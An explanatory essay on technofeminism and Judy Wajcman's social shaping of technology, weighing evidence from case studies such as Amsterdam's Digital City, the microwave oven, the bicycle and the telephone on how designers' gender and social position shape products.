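# Technofeminism: how the gender and social position of developers shape technology

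## What does technofeminism claim about technology?

Technofeminism is a body of feminist social theory about how technology and gender affect each other. The sociologist Judy Wajcman named it, and *TechnoFeminism* (Wajcman, 2004) describes technology as both a source and a consequence of gender relations. Relations between men and women influence what people build, and what they build then influences those relations. This process is usually called mutual shaping.

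Both terms in the formula are broad. "Gender relations" includes who does which paid and unpaid work, who has authority, what counts as skill, and what people regard as manly or womanly. Wajcman's earlier book *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991) distinguishes three layers of the word "technology": physical objects such as cars and lathes, what people do with them, and what people know, including unwritten know-how that practitioners pass on to one another. This breadth matters because a group can control a technology without owning any machines if its members are the only people who know how to run them.

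### The two views it opposes

Technofeminism rejects the view that technology is neutral, meaning that a tool has no politics of its own and any good or harm comes from the people who use it. Much feminist writing of the 1970s assumed this neutrality and saw the problem as one of access, in which better schooling and fair hiring would be enough for girls to become engineers. Wajcman thinks those policies had limited success because they asked women to fit into careers that suit people without domestic duties, and did not ask men to make a similar change. This focus on access also left the machines themselves unexamined.

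Technofeminism also rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. On this view, engineers discover the next step, and their social position doesn't affect what they discover. Wajcman calls this idea depressing because it gives people no power over the direction of change. If it were true, people could welcome, adjust to or refuse a new machine, but they could not ask for a different one.

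Both views assume that it hardly matters who designed a technology or why, although one treats technology as passive and the other treats it as nearly all-powerful.

Wajcman's alternative is called the social shaping of technology, and she helped to establish it with a 1985 collection of that title, which she edited with Donald MacKenzie. It starts from the premise that engineers usually have several workable solutions, and that money, rivalry and the wish for control influence their choice alongside technical merit. Wajcman illustrates this with David Noble's history of automatic machine tools in the post-war United States. In one method, record playback, the machine repeated the movements of a skilled machinist. In the other, numerical control, it followed a mathematical program that a technician wrote. Managers and suppliers in the aerospace industry suppressed record playback because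 it left them dependent on unionised craft workers. They then discovered that they still needed skilled machinists to run the new machines, so the social relations that influenced the choice of machine did not determine what happened on the shop floor.

### From the print shop to a theory

Noble's story is about bosses and workers, as was most of the Marxist writing on technology from which Wajcman started. Feminists asked which workers it was about. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn gave the most influential answer in *Brothers* (1983), a study of typesetting in Britain. Employers there wanted new equipment that would make the expensive skills of the compositors, the men who set type, unnecessary. The compositors fought for the sole right to operate the equipment rather than trying to stop mechanisation, and they won, which kept unskilled women out of the trade. Wajcman stresses that the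 men's sense of being men was so bound up with the craft that they took the move from hot metal to computerised photocomposition as an affront to their masculinity.

Cockburn also argues more generally, in a passage that appears in the historical survey *Gender and Technology*, that a small physical difference between the sexes grows into a large social one because men build up bodily skills, tasks come to match those skills, and designers then choose tools to match the tasks. Her later fieldwork covered clothing manufacture, mail-order warehouses and hospital X-ray departments as they brought in computers. She found women operating the new machines but not managing, developing or maintaining the technology.

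This evidence comes from close observation of a handful of workplaces, and it shows much more about who controlled the machines than about whether the machines would otherwise have been different. One detail does concern design. According to Wajcman, employers in the printing trade chose the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard over the traditional typesetting keyboard to weaken the skilled men and open the work to lower-paid women. The men who ran the firms and the men who set the type wanted different keyboards, so knowing only that men made the decision would not have been enough to predict which keyboard they would choose.

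*Feminism Confronts Technology* extended the argument about the workplace to invention. Wajcman argues that new devices mostly come from modifying old ones, and that much of the knowledge this takes comes from handling the equipment. People whom a trade keeps away from its machines therefore lose the chance to improve them, whatever their formal education. She briefly cites women in First World War munitions factories, who redesigned the weapons they were making, as evidence that people who do work with the equipment can improve it. She then applied the argument to housework, medicine, houses and cities, and concluded that technologies reflect the people and the social setting that produced them.

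### Between the pessimists and the optimists

By 2004 she thought that book was too negative. She had described technology as something men shaped to the exclusion of women, and had paid too little attention to what women did with it.

Other feminists had been much more pessimistic. Maria Mies, a critic of reproductive and genetic engineering, argued that such technology is an instrument of domination whether women or men control it. FINRRAGE, an international network of radical feminists, campaigned against in vitro fertilisation on similar grounds. Wajcman credits them with foresight, since the technique later supplied embryos for stem cell research, and with looking for politics in the technology itself. But they underestimated how many women would want the treatment and how far that demand would drive its development. Mies's position also gives no support to the hope that more women engineers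 would improve matters, because it treats domination as built into the technology.

Cyberfeminism, a movement of the 1990s, was by contrast optimistic about technology. Its leading British writer, Sadie Plant, argued that digital networks suit women because the networks are fluid and have no centre, and that men were losing control of computing. Wajcman likes the energy of this work but accepts little of its argument. Plant's historical examples include the typing pool and the telephone exchange, which Wajcman regards as cases of women's subordination. Most women encountered computers at work, many of them in casual and badly paid jobs. And if digital technology is feminine by nature, it will free women whoever owns it, without anyone needing to organise. Wajcman calls this view determinism as well, though an optimistic form of it.

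Wajcman treats Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist and became a historian of science, with more respect than any other writer. Haraway's 1985 essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as a symbol for a feminism that would engage with science while criticising it. Wajcman adopts that stance. She also takes from Haraway the idea that scientific and technical work helps to define what a man or a woman is, so gender is not simply an outside influence on that work.

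Wajcman disputes Haraway's emphasis on new technology as a liberator and her preference for images over questions of money, jobs and equipment. Changing the body need not challenge gender norms. About two million American women had breast implants over thirty years, and Wajcman reads cosmetic surgery as mostly reinforcing stereotypes. When Haraway does give a practical example, it is the consensus conference, a Danish arrangement in which panels of ordinary citizens debate technology policy. Wajcman approves, but finds it "strangely pedestrian" beside the cyborg. The criticism is fair, although Wajcman's own proposals, such as better access to technical jobs and a fairer division of child care, are no less ordinary.

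### What mutual shaping looks like

The typewriter is her best historical case. Remington began selling it in the 1870s and built the first models in its sewing-machine workshops, so they stood on a cast-iron table and had a pedal to return the carriage. Commentators likened typing to playing the piano and called it suitable for educated young women. The design and the commentary helped make typing a respectable occupation for women, in offices that had until then been male. Male stenographers also typed in the 1880s, and a century later the personal computer put men back at the keyboard without embarrassment, which counts against the determinist view that the typewriter itself brought women into the office. The machine's domestic look owed a lot to which workshop happened to have room for it, so the case doesn't depend on a designer with views about women.

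Wajcman draws on the historian Nelly Oudshoorn for the example of the contraceptive pill, where a developer did make a choice. Gregory Pincus, the biologist who led the research, could have given users a cycle of any length. He chose one that imitated the "normal" month, partly for moral reasons and partly because of ideas about what was natural. Women who take the Pill consequently have the regular four-week cycle that he treated as normal, and cycles now vary less among women.

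In a later article, *Feminist theories of technology* (2009), Wajcman describes the relation between gender and technology as fluid and situated, meaning that it varies with time and place. A general claim that technology oppresses women, or that it frees them, will therefore be wrong in some cases.

### The people who were never in the room

Wajcman borrows heavily from actor-network theory, which studies technology as networks of people and things and counts the things as actors too. In its best-known example, a speed bump slows drivers as a police officer would. She objects to how its practitioners choose whom to study. They follow the actors who visibly try to influence a design and record their alliances and disputes, so they miss people who never got into the network. Since few women held senior posts in engineering or management, a researcher using this method meets mostly men, sees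 no conflict over gender, and easily concludes that gender played no part.

Wajcman's example is *Aramis, or The Love of Technology*, by the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Aramis was a planned transit system for Paris whose small, physically separate carriages were to run together as a train through the centre and then part for different destinations. Latour concluded that the project needed engineers, executives, politicians and the hardware itself to stay committed to one another, and that it died because their interest lapsed. He tells the story in many voices, including one for Aramis. Wajcman points out that the human voices belong to male designers, politicians and experts, a male professor and his male student. She then considers the passengers. Women's journeys tend to be shorter and more complicated than men's, with shopping, small children or other dependants along. Women also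 face more harassment on public transport, which makes a small separate cabin a serious flaw.

Her point is a valid criticism of Latour's choice of actors, but it is a conjecture about why Aramis failed. She words it as one, writing that important reasons for resistance "may" lie here. She cites no Parisian women who objected to the cabins and no evidence that their objections would have changed the plans.

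Wajcman concedes that the effects of exclusion are hard to analyse. Historians can find memos about objections that managers overruled, but there is no record of objections that nobody was present to raise, so they have to compare the real project with an imaginary one in which women took part. It would help to compare similar projects with different people on them. It would also help if a researcher could trace a feature that fails one group of users to a decision that no member of the group had a chance to question. Without such evidence, women's absence is a weak explanation for a project's failures, because few women worked on the successful engineering projects of the period either.

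### Why women's nature is no answer

Wajcman rejects the idea that women would design kinder technology because they are more caring. She considers this essentialism, the view that women, or men, share fixed traits that explain what they do. Many people made such arguments in the 1980s. Eco-feminists held that women are closer to nature than men are, and Mike Cooley, a male critic of industrial design, complained that technology lacked "female values" such as intuition and compassion.

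Wajcman argues from history that warmth and nurturing became women's virtues in societies where men held power and women looked after the home, so an engineering based on those virtues would carry over that arrangement. Her argument from anthropology is stronger, because counterexamples can refute a claim about all women. Marilyn Strathern and other anthropologists found no behaviour that every culture counts as feminine. The supposedly female sense of harmony with nature also appears in African and Aboriginal world views and among European romantic conservatives. Wajcman thinks women do share a social position, in that powerful institutions have kept them at the margins, though in very different ways.

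Intersectionality is the idea that gender, race, class and other social positions combine, so that nobody can understand one of them alone. Wajcman writes at the start of *TechnoFeminism* that "gender is not the only axis of social hierarchy and identity". One of her examples comes from the film scholar Richard Dyer, who showed that the people who developed photographic chemistry and lighting from the mid-nineteenth century aimed to make white faces look right. Cinema inherited their methods, which put black actors at a disadvantage whenever they shared a shot with white ones, and the developers' sex does not explain this. Another example is the mobile phone, which may feel like freedom to a young woman in a rich country. It means something else to women who do low-paid electronics assembly abroad, or who live amid the fighting over Central African coltan, a mineral that phones require.

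### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of the subject tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Designs favour some users over others.
- The favouring follows from who makes the designs, and under what social relations.
- Changing who makes them would change the designs.

Wajcman states without qualification that designs favour some users. One example is film stock, and another is cities laid out around the car, which disadvantage women in particular.

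She is nearly as firm that the cause is social relations: employers' wish for cheap labour, military funding, the division of housework, and men's hold on technical training. The popular version, in which a product mirrors the identity of the people who built it, leaves out most of this. Her work gives that version some support. She says the imagined customer for the "smart house" is a gadget-loving man in the designer's own image, and designers assuming that everyone shares their tastes is one plausible way for makers' identity to shape a product. But she does not make this a general law. Men's interests conflict, as the keyboard shows. Makers also lose control of what they make. Women used the telephone, which was meant for business, to socialise, and the microwave oven, first aimed at single men, ended up among the kitchen appliances.

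Wajcman is more cautious about what changing the developers would achieve. In both books she writes that bringing more women into technical work "may" lead to significant advances in redesigning technology. In 1991 she added that access alone will not succeed, because the institutions themselves rest on inequality, and that wider political and economic structures limit what anyone can achieve by redesigning single products. The 2004 book states more boldly that women's under-representation profoundly affects how the world is made, but she couples this claim with changes in working hours, child care and the culture of engineering. Other people have extended her argument into an unconditional promise that a mixed team will build a fairer product.

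The prediction is also hard to reconcile with her rejection of essentialism, because if women share no fixed traits, it is unclear why a design should change when more of them work on it. She could answer that women currently do different work from men and face different risks, and so know different things, as the munitions workers knew their weapons. The prediction then depends on what a particular engineer has experienced and feels free to mention. A father who takes a pram on the metro every day might have noticed the problem with Aramis, while a woman who had got into engineering by behaving as much like her male colleagues as possible might have noticed it too but kept quiet.

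## How can a designer's social position get into a design?

If makers' social position affects what they make, as Wajcman claims, there has to be a route from the person to the product. French and Dutch researchers described one in the 1990s, and it doesn't require anyone to want to exclude anybody:

1. Designers form a picture of the future user, often without noticing.
2. Where they know little about other people, they fill in the picture from their own tastes, skills and circumstances.
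3. They turn the picture into features, default settings and abilities that a user must have.
4. People who match the picture find the product easy to use. Everyone else has to adapt or leave.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich. A script is the set of abilities, actions and responsibilities that a design requires users to have or take on. For example, the script of a ticket machine that takes only bank cards includes having a bank account. A user representation is designers' picture of the future user, whether or not they state it. They can build it openly, by running surveys or testing a prototype on people, or leave it unexamined. In the I-methodology, a very common unexamined method, designers treat their own preferences and skills as typical of users.

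In the mid-1990s, Ellen van Oost and Nelly Oudshoorn, the historian whose account of the contraceptive pill Wajcman used, added gender to this scheme. They call a script with a gendered pattern a gender script. Designers can create one by picturing a man as the user, or by picturing nobody in particular and ending up requiring something that more men than women have, such as experience with computers. The second kind favours men only as long as men have more of that experience, so it could disappear without anyone changing the product.

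In *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam* (1999), Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn applied these ideas to a project whose founders wanted to include everybody.

### A city for everybody

The Digital City (De Digitale Stad) was a computer network that opened in Amsterdam on 15 January 1994. Marleen Stikker, who had helped to organise debates at the political and cultural centre De Balie, started the project. The city council paid for it as a ten-week experiment around the local elections in March, because turnout at the previous elections had been low. People dialled in with a modem and found menus named after places in a town. They collected e-mail at the post office, read about local politics at the town hall and reached the wider Internet through the central station.

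The founders promised in their proposal that the city would be "extremely public-friendly, so that computer illiterates can participate too". They gave out free e-mail accounts, ran a telephone help desk and put terminals in public places, including an old people's home. Within a week the city had more than 3,500 residents, and Amsterdam's shops had sold out of modems.

That April two researchers, Schalken and Tops, surveyed the residents. Most were young and highly educated, and only 9% were women. A third had little or no earlier experience of computer networks, so the project brought in newcomers, but they were much like the people already online. The organisers knew about the shortage of women but did not treat it as urgent.

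Rommes and her co-authors interviewed the founders four years later and read the project's papers. They looked for gender at three levels taken from the philosopher Sandra Harding: structure (who did which work), symbolism (the values and images people associated with the project) and identity (people's attitudes, interests and ways of learning).

### Who did the work

Stikker gathered about thirty volunteers from her own contacts, mainly artists, graphic designers and media people, very few of whom had used the Internet. Four women and about fifteen men met to plan the city and invent its vocabulary. A core group of three then decided which of their ideas were feasible. The three were Stikker, the journalist Joost Flint, who wrote the policy papers and the user's manual, and Felipe Rodriguez, one of four male hackers who ran a network called HackTic. None had formal training in computing.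 Stikker had studied philosophy, and Rodriguez, who described himself as "not a programmer, just someone who understands computers", had managed a restaurant.

Stikker and Rodriguez did most of the programming, although Stikker could not have built the technical part alone. Across the project, women did creative, assisting and policy work, while male hackers dominated the programming. The ordinary citizens the founders had in mind took no part in the work.

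This is the most solid part of the study because it rests on counting who did which job. But a division of labour doesn't by itself shape a menu. Rommes and colleagues propose that the link was the project's informality. The volunteers were unpaid, so the leaders let them follow their enthusiasms, and Flint recalled evenings of drinking after which "the plan got adjusted". Nobody drew up a profile of the users, so the group fell back on their shared fascination with the new technology.

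### What the network was for

One of the founders' two aims was to show people what the Internet could do. When the interviewer asked Rodriguez what users had wanted, he laughed and said the founders had "not built [it] because people wanted it so badly" but because they thought the Internet was important. The manual and the newspapers described travelling the world, excitement and adventure. The authors use a distinction made by Arnold Pacey, a writer on the culture of technology, between virtuosity values, which treat technical mastery as valuable for its own sake, and values that start from users' needs. They class this aim as masculine because Western culture associates virtuosity with men.

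The other aim was political debate. Men were more active than women in Dutch politics, and residents discussed town planning, the expansion of Schiphol Airport, information technology and racial discrimination. The authors consider these topics neutral or masculine.

This argument about symbolism is much weaker than the one about who did the work. Rodriguez's answer is good evidence that nobody asked the users, but it doesn't show that the promise of adventure kept women away. The authors have no testimony from a woman who lost interest after seeing the publicity. It's also hard to see why town planning or racial discrimination should appeal more to men.

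### Learning by pressing buttons

The study comes closest to tracing the whole route from person to product in its account of the interface. The founders started from FreePort, a simple menu program that American community networks already used. They translated most of it into Dutch but ran out of time to change the command keys. They also wanted to leave their own mark on it, and to offer everything the Internet could do rather than what Stikker called an "amputated" version. So Rodriguez added about six other programs, and the function of a key now changed from one program to another.

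The founders wrote little guidance into the system. Rodriguez's reason was that he had enjoyed learning about the Internet by exploring it. "You have to keep things exciting; discovering is important," he said. A newcomer therefore needed the confidence to press things without knowing what they would do. The paper also criticizes the program for not opening with a help screen. That seems a small point, since Help was the first item on the main menu, though a person who had never used a menu might not have known to choose it.

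Flint wrote the manual in the same way, by learning the system and then writing down what he had learned. It was "very much written from my own experience", he said. In it he assured readers that the basic actions were fairly easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before. The founders had promised to include "computer illiterates", who were now left out, though nobody seems to have decided to exclude them.

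The evidence so far comes from the designers themselves, but the link to women comes from other research. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, had found that learning by trial and error was more common among boys than girls. More Dutch men than women had also used a computer. Both are plausible reasons for the 9%, but they concern averages in the population, and nobody had observed a woman trying the original interface and giving up.

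Some of the choices were practical rather than matters of taste. The command keys stayed as they were because time was short, and FreePort appealed to the founders partly because they could get its source code and alter it.

### People who did not match the picture

Later research on the same network does look at users. Rommes (2000), in *Gendered User-Representations*, studied the graphical second interface, which opened in October 1994. The staff were so busy that residents could influence it only by doing the programming themselves, unpaid. Four male hackers did, which made a team of six men and one woman. The new version needed at least a PC with a 386 processor, a colour monitor and a fast modem. Few home users had such equipment yet, and women residents generally had older machines and slower connections than the men. To talk to another resident, people now had to leave the interface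 and start a different program. Women had more contact with fellow residents than men did, so this affected them more. The designers kept a text version for people with older hardware, but they themselves called it annoying to navigate. Rommes takes this as support for Akrich's view that "implicit methods seem to be more powerful than explicit ones" in forming a picture of the user.

In the same article, however, she reports that women were on the whole more positive than men about how easy the original interface was to use, even though its learning style was supposed to suit men. A reasonable explanation is that the women who found it baffling may have left before anyone could survey them. If so, we can't tell from the survey how many there were.

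To see the barriers directly, Rommes, in *Worlds Apart* (2001), sat with ten first-time users of the network as they tried its third interface, from 1996, and asked them to think aloud. Six were women, and their ages ranged from 44 to 70. Nine came from a free municipal course in basic computer skills.

The designers saw the Digital City as a public forum for politics and culture, but the ten visitors expected it to resemble Amsterdam, with shops, trams, cafés and street maps. All but one thought the "inhabitants" button referred to people who lived in Amsterdam, when it meant registered users. Those who pressed it were asked for a password, and if they cancelled they read that "the owner of this building thinks you should not be here". Almost all those without Internet experience pressed an advertisement because they mistook it for a start button, and the link took them out of the Digital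 City without their knowing it. After an hour, none of the ten had worked out what the network was for.

The script was plainly a bad fit for these people, but only part of the problem seems to be a gender script. The city metaphor confused both women and men, including two with plenty of Internet experience. Rommes attributes this to the distance between the visitors' everyday lives and the designers' work in cultural politics. Women and men differed more clearly over learning by playing around. Of the four men and six women, only Jan and Ferdi considered coming back, and both were men who enjoyed learning that way. Judith, who had used the Internet daily for two months, disliked the time it wasted and said she would have given up on her own. The group is too small to establish a difference between women and men, but the pattern is worth following up.

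### The project leader was a woman

Stikker had the idea, led the project, sat in the core group and helped write the code. Other women helped plan the city and moderated its discussions. If designers' sex decided what they designed, women should have used this network in unusually large numbers.

She had tried Freenets, the American-style community networks, and met "boys, mostly science students" there. "They were not my kind of people," she said, and they weren't discussing her issues. So she set out to make the Internet attractive to people like her by giving art and politics a larger place. This is the I-methodology again, with a woman using it. Her tastes did get into the design, but they were the tastes of someone who worked in culture and politics and found new media exciting. She was not personally interested in women's issues and didn't set out to recruit women, although her network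 of friends and contacts brought in several who were still active online years later.

Other women adjusted to existing Internet conventions. Marianne van den Boomen, one of the moderators, said she had quickly changed her style to fit them.

Rommes and her co-authors separate sex from masculinity. They write that not all the designers were male, but all were "masculine in their use of, experience with and attitude towards technology". This fits Wajcman's rejection of essentialism because it treats masculinity as a set of habits that women can also acquire. It also explains why adding a few women to a team that already shares an outlook may change very little.

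But if researchers call designers masculine because they enjoy experimenting with computers, and then call the design masculine because such people made it, no team could be a counterexample. Any woman whose design suits men would be classed as masculine. It would be safer to name the traits. The designers had computer experience, liked to explore and had time to do it. Researchers can measure these traits before looking at who uses the product, and use them to make a testable prediction that men without them would stop using the product as readily as women without them.

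Later events suggest that intention mattered more than sex. According to Rommes's outline of her thesis, *Introduction of my research on ‘gender in a digital city’*, the women among the designers did not create any spaces for women. A separate women's group did so in the third interface. Even with a purpose and an organisation behind it, the group ran into problems because the system had become hard to change by then.

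### A second network

According to AcaWiki's summary, *Configuring the User as Everybody*, a 2004 article by Oudshoorn, Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra compared the Digital City with New Topia, a Dutch network of the same period that people used through a television and a telephone line. A company that made the equipment funded New Topia, which was meant for entertainment and companionship rather than politics. Like the Digital City, it had a city theme and was intended for "everybody". Its designers were mostly men, and they did only limited testing before the launch. Fuller testing afterwards showed that the main users were young single men who did not own a computer. Other groups disliked the combination of television and telephone and found few services they wanted.

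The Digital City's trouble can't have come only from hackers, a shortage of money or an interest in politics. Volunteers with democratic ideals ran it, while New Topia had a different purpose and a commercial sponsor with every reason to want a wide market, yet the two ended up with much the same users.

Comparing the two projects does not show which of their shared features was responsible. Both had mostly male designers, defined the user as an unspecified "everybody", and did little early testing. If the last two were enough to cause the problem, a team of women who tested nothing might have produced an equally narrow network that included a different group of people. Separating these causes would take a third project with, for example, mostly male designers and thorough testing on varied users.

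### What would count against a gender script

Case studies like these are useful for showing that a mechanism exists. In the Digital City, one can trace the decision to offer little explanation back to a particular person's reason for it, which a survey of users would not have revealed. The interviews took place four years later, and people may have remembered events as more orderly than they were, but the founders had no obvious motive for describing themselves as uninterested in what users wanted.

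These studies are much worse at showing how large the effect was. The researchers knew that 9% of the residents were women before they started looking for causes, so they could treat any design decision as a possible cause. If 40% had been women, a researcher could have explained the success by the homely city metaphor, the Dutch menus, the help desk and the woman in charge, all of which were really there. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams criticise studies of designers and users for staying within a single setting, and argue for following technologies over longer periods and in several places. Rommes did part of this in her doctoral thesis, *Gender scripts and the internet* (2002), which followed the Digital City through three interfaces.

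Networks with quite different designs had roughly as few women, which is some evidence against the gender-script explanation. Pitkow and Recker's *Results from the First World Wide Web User Survey* reports that 94% of respondents in January 1994 were male. Georgia Tech's *Gender*, a page of results from a later survey in the same series, puts women at 7.2% of European respondents and 17.1% of US respondents in April 1995. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the first survey reached mostly users of specialised Unix machines, so the figures are rough. Still, the Digital City's 9% looks ordinary for Europe at the time.

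In *Fishing with false teeth* (1997), Bergman and van Zoonen had already concluded that, although the complicated interface and the loss of the public terminals discouraged women, men would probably have dominated the network anyway, because access to new technology followed existing social divisions. Stikker similarly argued that the first places with Internet access were technical universities and workplaces full of men, and that bad software was a barrier for both sexes.

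Rommes and her co-authors could reply that a project that tried so hard to reach everybody should have beaten the average, and that the design explains why it didn't. The figures are consistent with that reading too. But given the comparison, there is no basis for attributing the whole gap between 9% and half to the founders' decisions.

A rise in women's share while the design became less suitable for them would also count against the explanation. *Demographics and Sociographics of the Digital City* (van den Besselaar and Beckers, 1998) reports that women made up 16% of respondents when residents were surveyed again in 1996 and, in preliminary results, 21% in 1998. The rise to 16% came after the redesign that Rommes considers a step backwards for women. The samples over-represent keen users (22% of the 1996 respondents had a home page on the network, against 7% of registered residents),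 and women's share might have grown faster with a better interface. But the spread of computers and Internet access seems to have outweighed whatever harm the redesign did.

There is little evidence on whether public terminals helped women. They should have, since women were less likely to own a computer. Rommes and her co-authors say that figures from a community network in Santa Monica, California, do not support this, but Bergman and van Zoonen cite one of the same studies, by Collins-Jarvis, as evidence that terminals lower some of the barriers. In Amsterdam, no one recorded how many women used the terminals, but the designers had the impression that the typical user was a twenty-year-old man.

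The most useful test would compare women and men with the same computer experience and free time on the same interface. If they did equally well, experience would explain the result, and the gender script would consist of fewer women having had the chance to get that experience. It would still be a real barrier, but a computer course might help as much as a new design. No one ran that comparison on the Digital City, and nobody could rerun the project with different founders, which is one reason other researchers have turned to experiments that give many programmers the same task.

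## Do makers or users decide what a technology becomes?

The studies of the Digital City follow a design from its makers to its first users. Most products keep changing after that, because people use them in ways nobody planned and companies alter them to suit buyers. Judy Wajcman welcomes this as evidence against determinism. It also complicates attempts to explain a product by the men who designed it, since makers' social position matters less if users can remake the product.

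### An oven that changed departments

In *Gender and technology in the making* (1993), Cockburn and Ormrod followed the microwave oven from the design office through the factory and the shop to the kitchen. Few researchers had studied both design and use, and Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra call this the most comprehensive study to do so (quoted in Pixelcharmer's *Studies of Design and Use*).

The microwave oven came out of military radar, and the US navy used an early version to prepare food on submarines. When manufacturers turned to the home, according to Wajcman, they expected men, especially single men, to use it to reheat ready-made food. Shops therefore sold it next to hi-fi equipment, televisions and video recorders, which the trade calls "brown goods" and presents as clever machines that take some skill to handle. It sold poorly there, and manufacturers then remade it as a "white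 good" for a housewife who still wanted to cook. Shops moved it next to the fridges and washing machines. White goods are supposed to be simple and serviceable, so the oven was no longer presented as a clever machine at about the time it began to be marketed to women.

Men and women did different work at every stage. The engineers and managers who designed the oven were men who had little to do with cooking. Women worked on the production line, and female home economists tested how well the oven cooked. They thought of their job as "a kind of engineering or science", but the engineers did not. Cockburn told the magazine Vice that men did the repairs and had authority about the technology when selling to customers, while shops valued women as friendly assistants who would not intimidate women customers. At home, women mostly did the cooking.

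Wajcman cites manufacturers' neglect of browning, which cooks care about, as evidence that the home economists had little influence. This inference is plausible, but microwaves leave the surface of food too cool to brown whoever designs the oven, and fixing this requires a grill or hot air, which costs money. It would help to know whether the home economists asked for a grill and how manufacturers responded.

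The American history also fits badly with the idea that makers began with men in mind. Raytheon's first oven for home kitchens, in 1967, cost about $500, and Vice describes early advertisements in which well-dressed housewives lift roasts out of it. Silva (2000), in *The cook, the cooker and the gendering of the kitchen*, dates the microwave's introduction to the late 1980s and 1990s, twenty years after Raytheon's model, so the accounts probably describe different markets. Cockburn and Ormrod worked in Britain. American engineering departments in 1967 were about as male as British ones, yet advertisers there targeted women from the start, so the sex of the designers can't explain why makers began with men in one country and women in the other.

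Women don't seem to have used the oven according to the second plan either. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology, told Vice that nobody used the manufacturers' microwave cookbooks, partly because much of the food tasted terrible. People mostly used the oven to reheat things. Wajcman says manufacturers first intended it for reheating, though for a different customer.

Both makers and users shaped the microwave. Its makers had to rethink it when customers did not buy it as a leisure gadget, and people at home decided how to use it. But the makers also designed the second version, and buyers could only choose among the ovens on sale.

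### When a machine counts as working

Sociologists use the term interpretative flexibility to mean that different groups can understand and use the same object differently, and even disagree about whether it works. Pinch and Bijker (1984) took the idea from the sociology of science, where it referred to scientists reading the same result in different ways, and applied it to technology in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*.

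Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s young, athletic men rode a machine with a very high front wheel, and the danger was part of its appeal. Older men considered it unsafe, and women had the further problem of riding it in a long skirt. Each group therefore wanted something different from the next model. The air-filled tyre was introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists did not see vibration as a problem, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races. They then accepted it as a way of going faster. Pinch and Bijker use the term closure for the point when the disagreement ends and one version becomes standard, as the low-wheeled safety bicycle did by the end of the century.

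A dispute over a technology can end without anyone answering the original question. In *The Other Kitchen Debate*, Gamber (2022) describes how American politicians, regulators, advertisers, home economists and consumers argued in the 1970s and early 1980s over whether microwave ovens were dangerous. By the early 1990s, the Cold War was ending, far more American women had paid jobs, and the media no longer saw much difference between the hazards of a microwave and those of an ordinary cooker. People came to treat the microwave as just another kitchen appliance, although nobody had settled whether its radiation was harmful.

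Money can also settle which design wins before most users have a say. Wajcman gives the example of the refrigerator, which American households could once buy in a gas or an electric version. She says both were equally effective, but General Electric could afford to develop and market the electric one, and the makers of gas refrigerators could not keep up. Households that would have preferred gas could then no longer buy it.

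People who are neither makers nor users can also shape a technology. Monica Casper and Adele Clarke studied the Pap smear, the cervical cancer test, which Wajcman calls "a rather recalcitrant tool". It became the standard test partly because laboratories hired women as technicians to do difficult work for low pay. The women's health movement later changed parts of the procedure from outside. A researcher who interviewed only inventors and patients would have missed both the technicians and the activists.

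### Houses, shavers and telephones

The smart house shows how a design can limit what users can do with it. Anne-Jorunn Berg, a Norwegian sociologist, examined American prototypes from the late 1980s and talked to their developers. The houses could control lighting, heating, security and entertainment from a central system, but they did very little to help with cleaning, washing or tidying. The developers, who were men, had hardly thought about housework or asked the women who did it. Wajcman interprets this as designing a house rather than a home, for a customer much like themselves.

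Developers may have left housework out simply because a computer can switch on a lamp far more easily than it can fold a shirt. Berg's interviews count somewhat against this explanation, because developers who had tried to automate housework and failed would have had something to say about the attempt. Householders could do little about the omission. They could refuse to buy the house, but interpreting it differently would not make it do the laundry.

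Ellen van Oost, who helped develop the idea of the gender script, compared the electric shavers that the Dutch company Philips designed for men with those it designed for women. The men's models had adjustable settings and, later, electronic displays, and their styling drew attention to the technology. The women's models looked like cosmetics, and their cases hid the screws. Van Oost concluded that Philips was producing gender along with shavers, because a man's shaver encouraged him to think of himself as good with machines and a woman's did not.

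Van Oost has good evidence of how the two products differed and how the company thought of its customers, but much weaker evidence of how the shavers affected anyone. A woman could buy the men's model, and a woman with the Ladyshave could still be an engineer. Philips also had a commercial reason to exaggerate the difference, since a couple who thought they needed separate shavers would buy two. One hidden screw makes little difference to how a woman sees herself, so van Oost's conclusion is more convincing as a claim about the combined effect of many such products, which a study of one company's shavers can't test.

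Users had the most success in shaping the telephone. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that the men who ran the early American telephone companies, many of whom came from the telegraph business, sold it as a tool for commerce and practical errands such as ordering groceries. They regarded chatting as a misuse. In 1909 a manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of calls from a residential exchange, classed 30% of them as idle gossip, and wanted to reduce such calls. The companies did not seriously advertise the telephone for friendly conversation until the late 1920s. By then their customers, especially women, had been using it that way for decades.

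Women could change what the telephone was for without an engineer's help, because a line that carried grocery orders could also carry gossip. People who wanted a house that did the washing, however, needed an engineer.

### Does a machine have any politics of its own?

The British sociologists Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar would object to that distinction. In work from the 1990s they argued that interpretative flexibility has no stopping point, and that sympathetic researchers, feminists included, had suffered a failure of nerve by stopping early. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

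1. Nobody has direct access to what a machine can do. People learn about it through tests, manuals, experts and stories.
2. These accounts can always differ, and the one that prevails does so because it persuades people.
3. A claim that a machine has politics built into it is therefore one more account, which the critic presents as a fact about the machine.
4. Feminists who say that a technology embodies men's interests give the machine a fixed nature, and usually give men and women fixed natures as well. They have rejected essentialism about people only to bring it back through the equipment.

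In a 1992 article, Grint and Woolgar argued that even the apparently plain facts of a shooting, such as what caused the injury, depend on somebody's description. Rob Kling, who studied the social side of computing, answered that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with a dozen roses than with bullets.

Wajcman concedes that early feminist work often treated gender as fixed before a technology existed and then built into it. The studies she calls technofeminist assume instead that people's interests form along with the technology. She cites the philosopher Judith Butler, who sees gender as something people do repeatedly rather than something they have. The typewriter is a good example of interests forming with a technology, because nobody could have had an interest in keeping typing feminine before there were typists.

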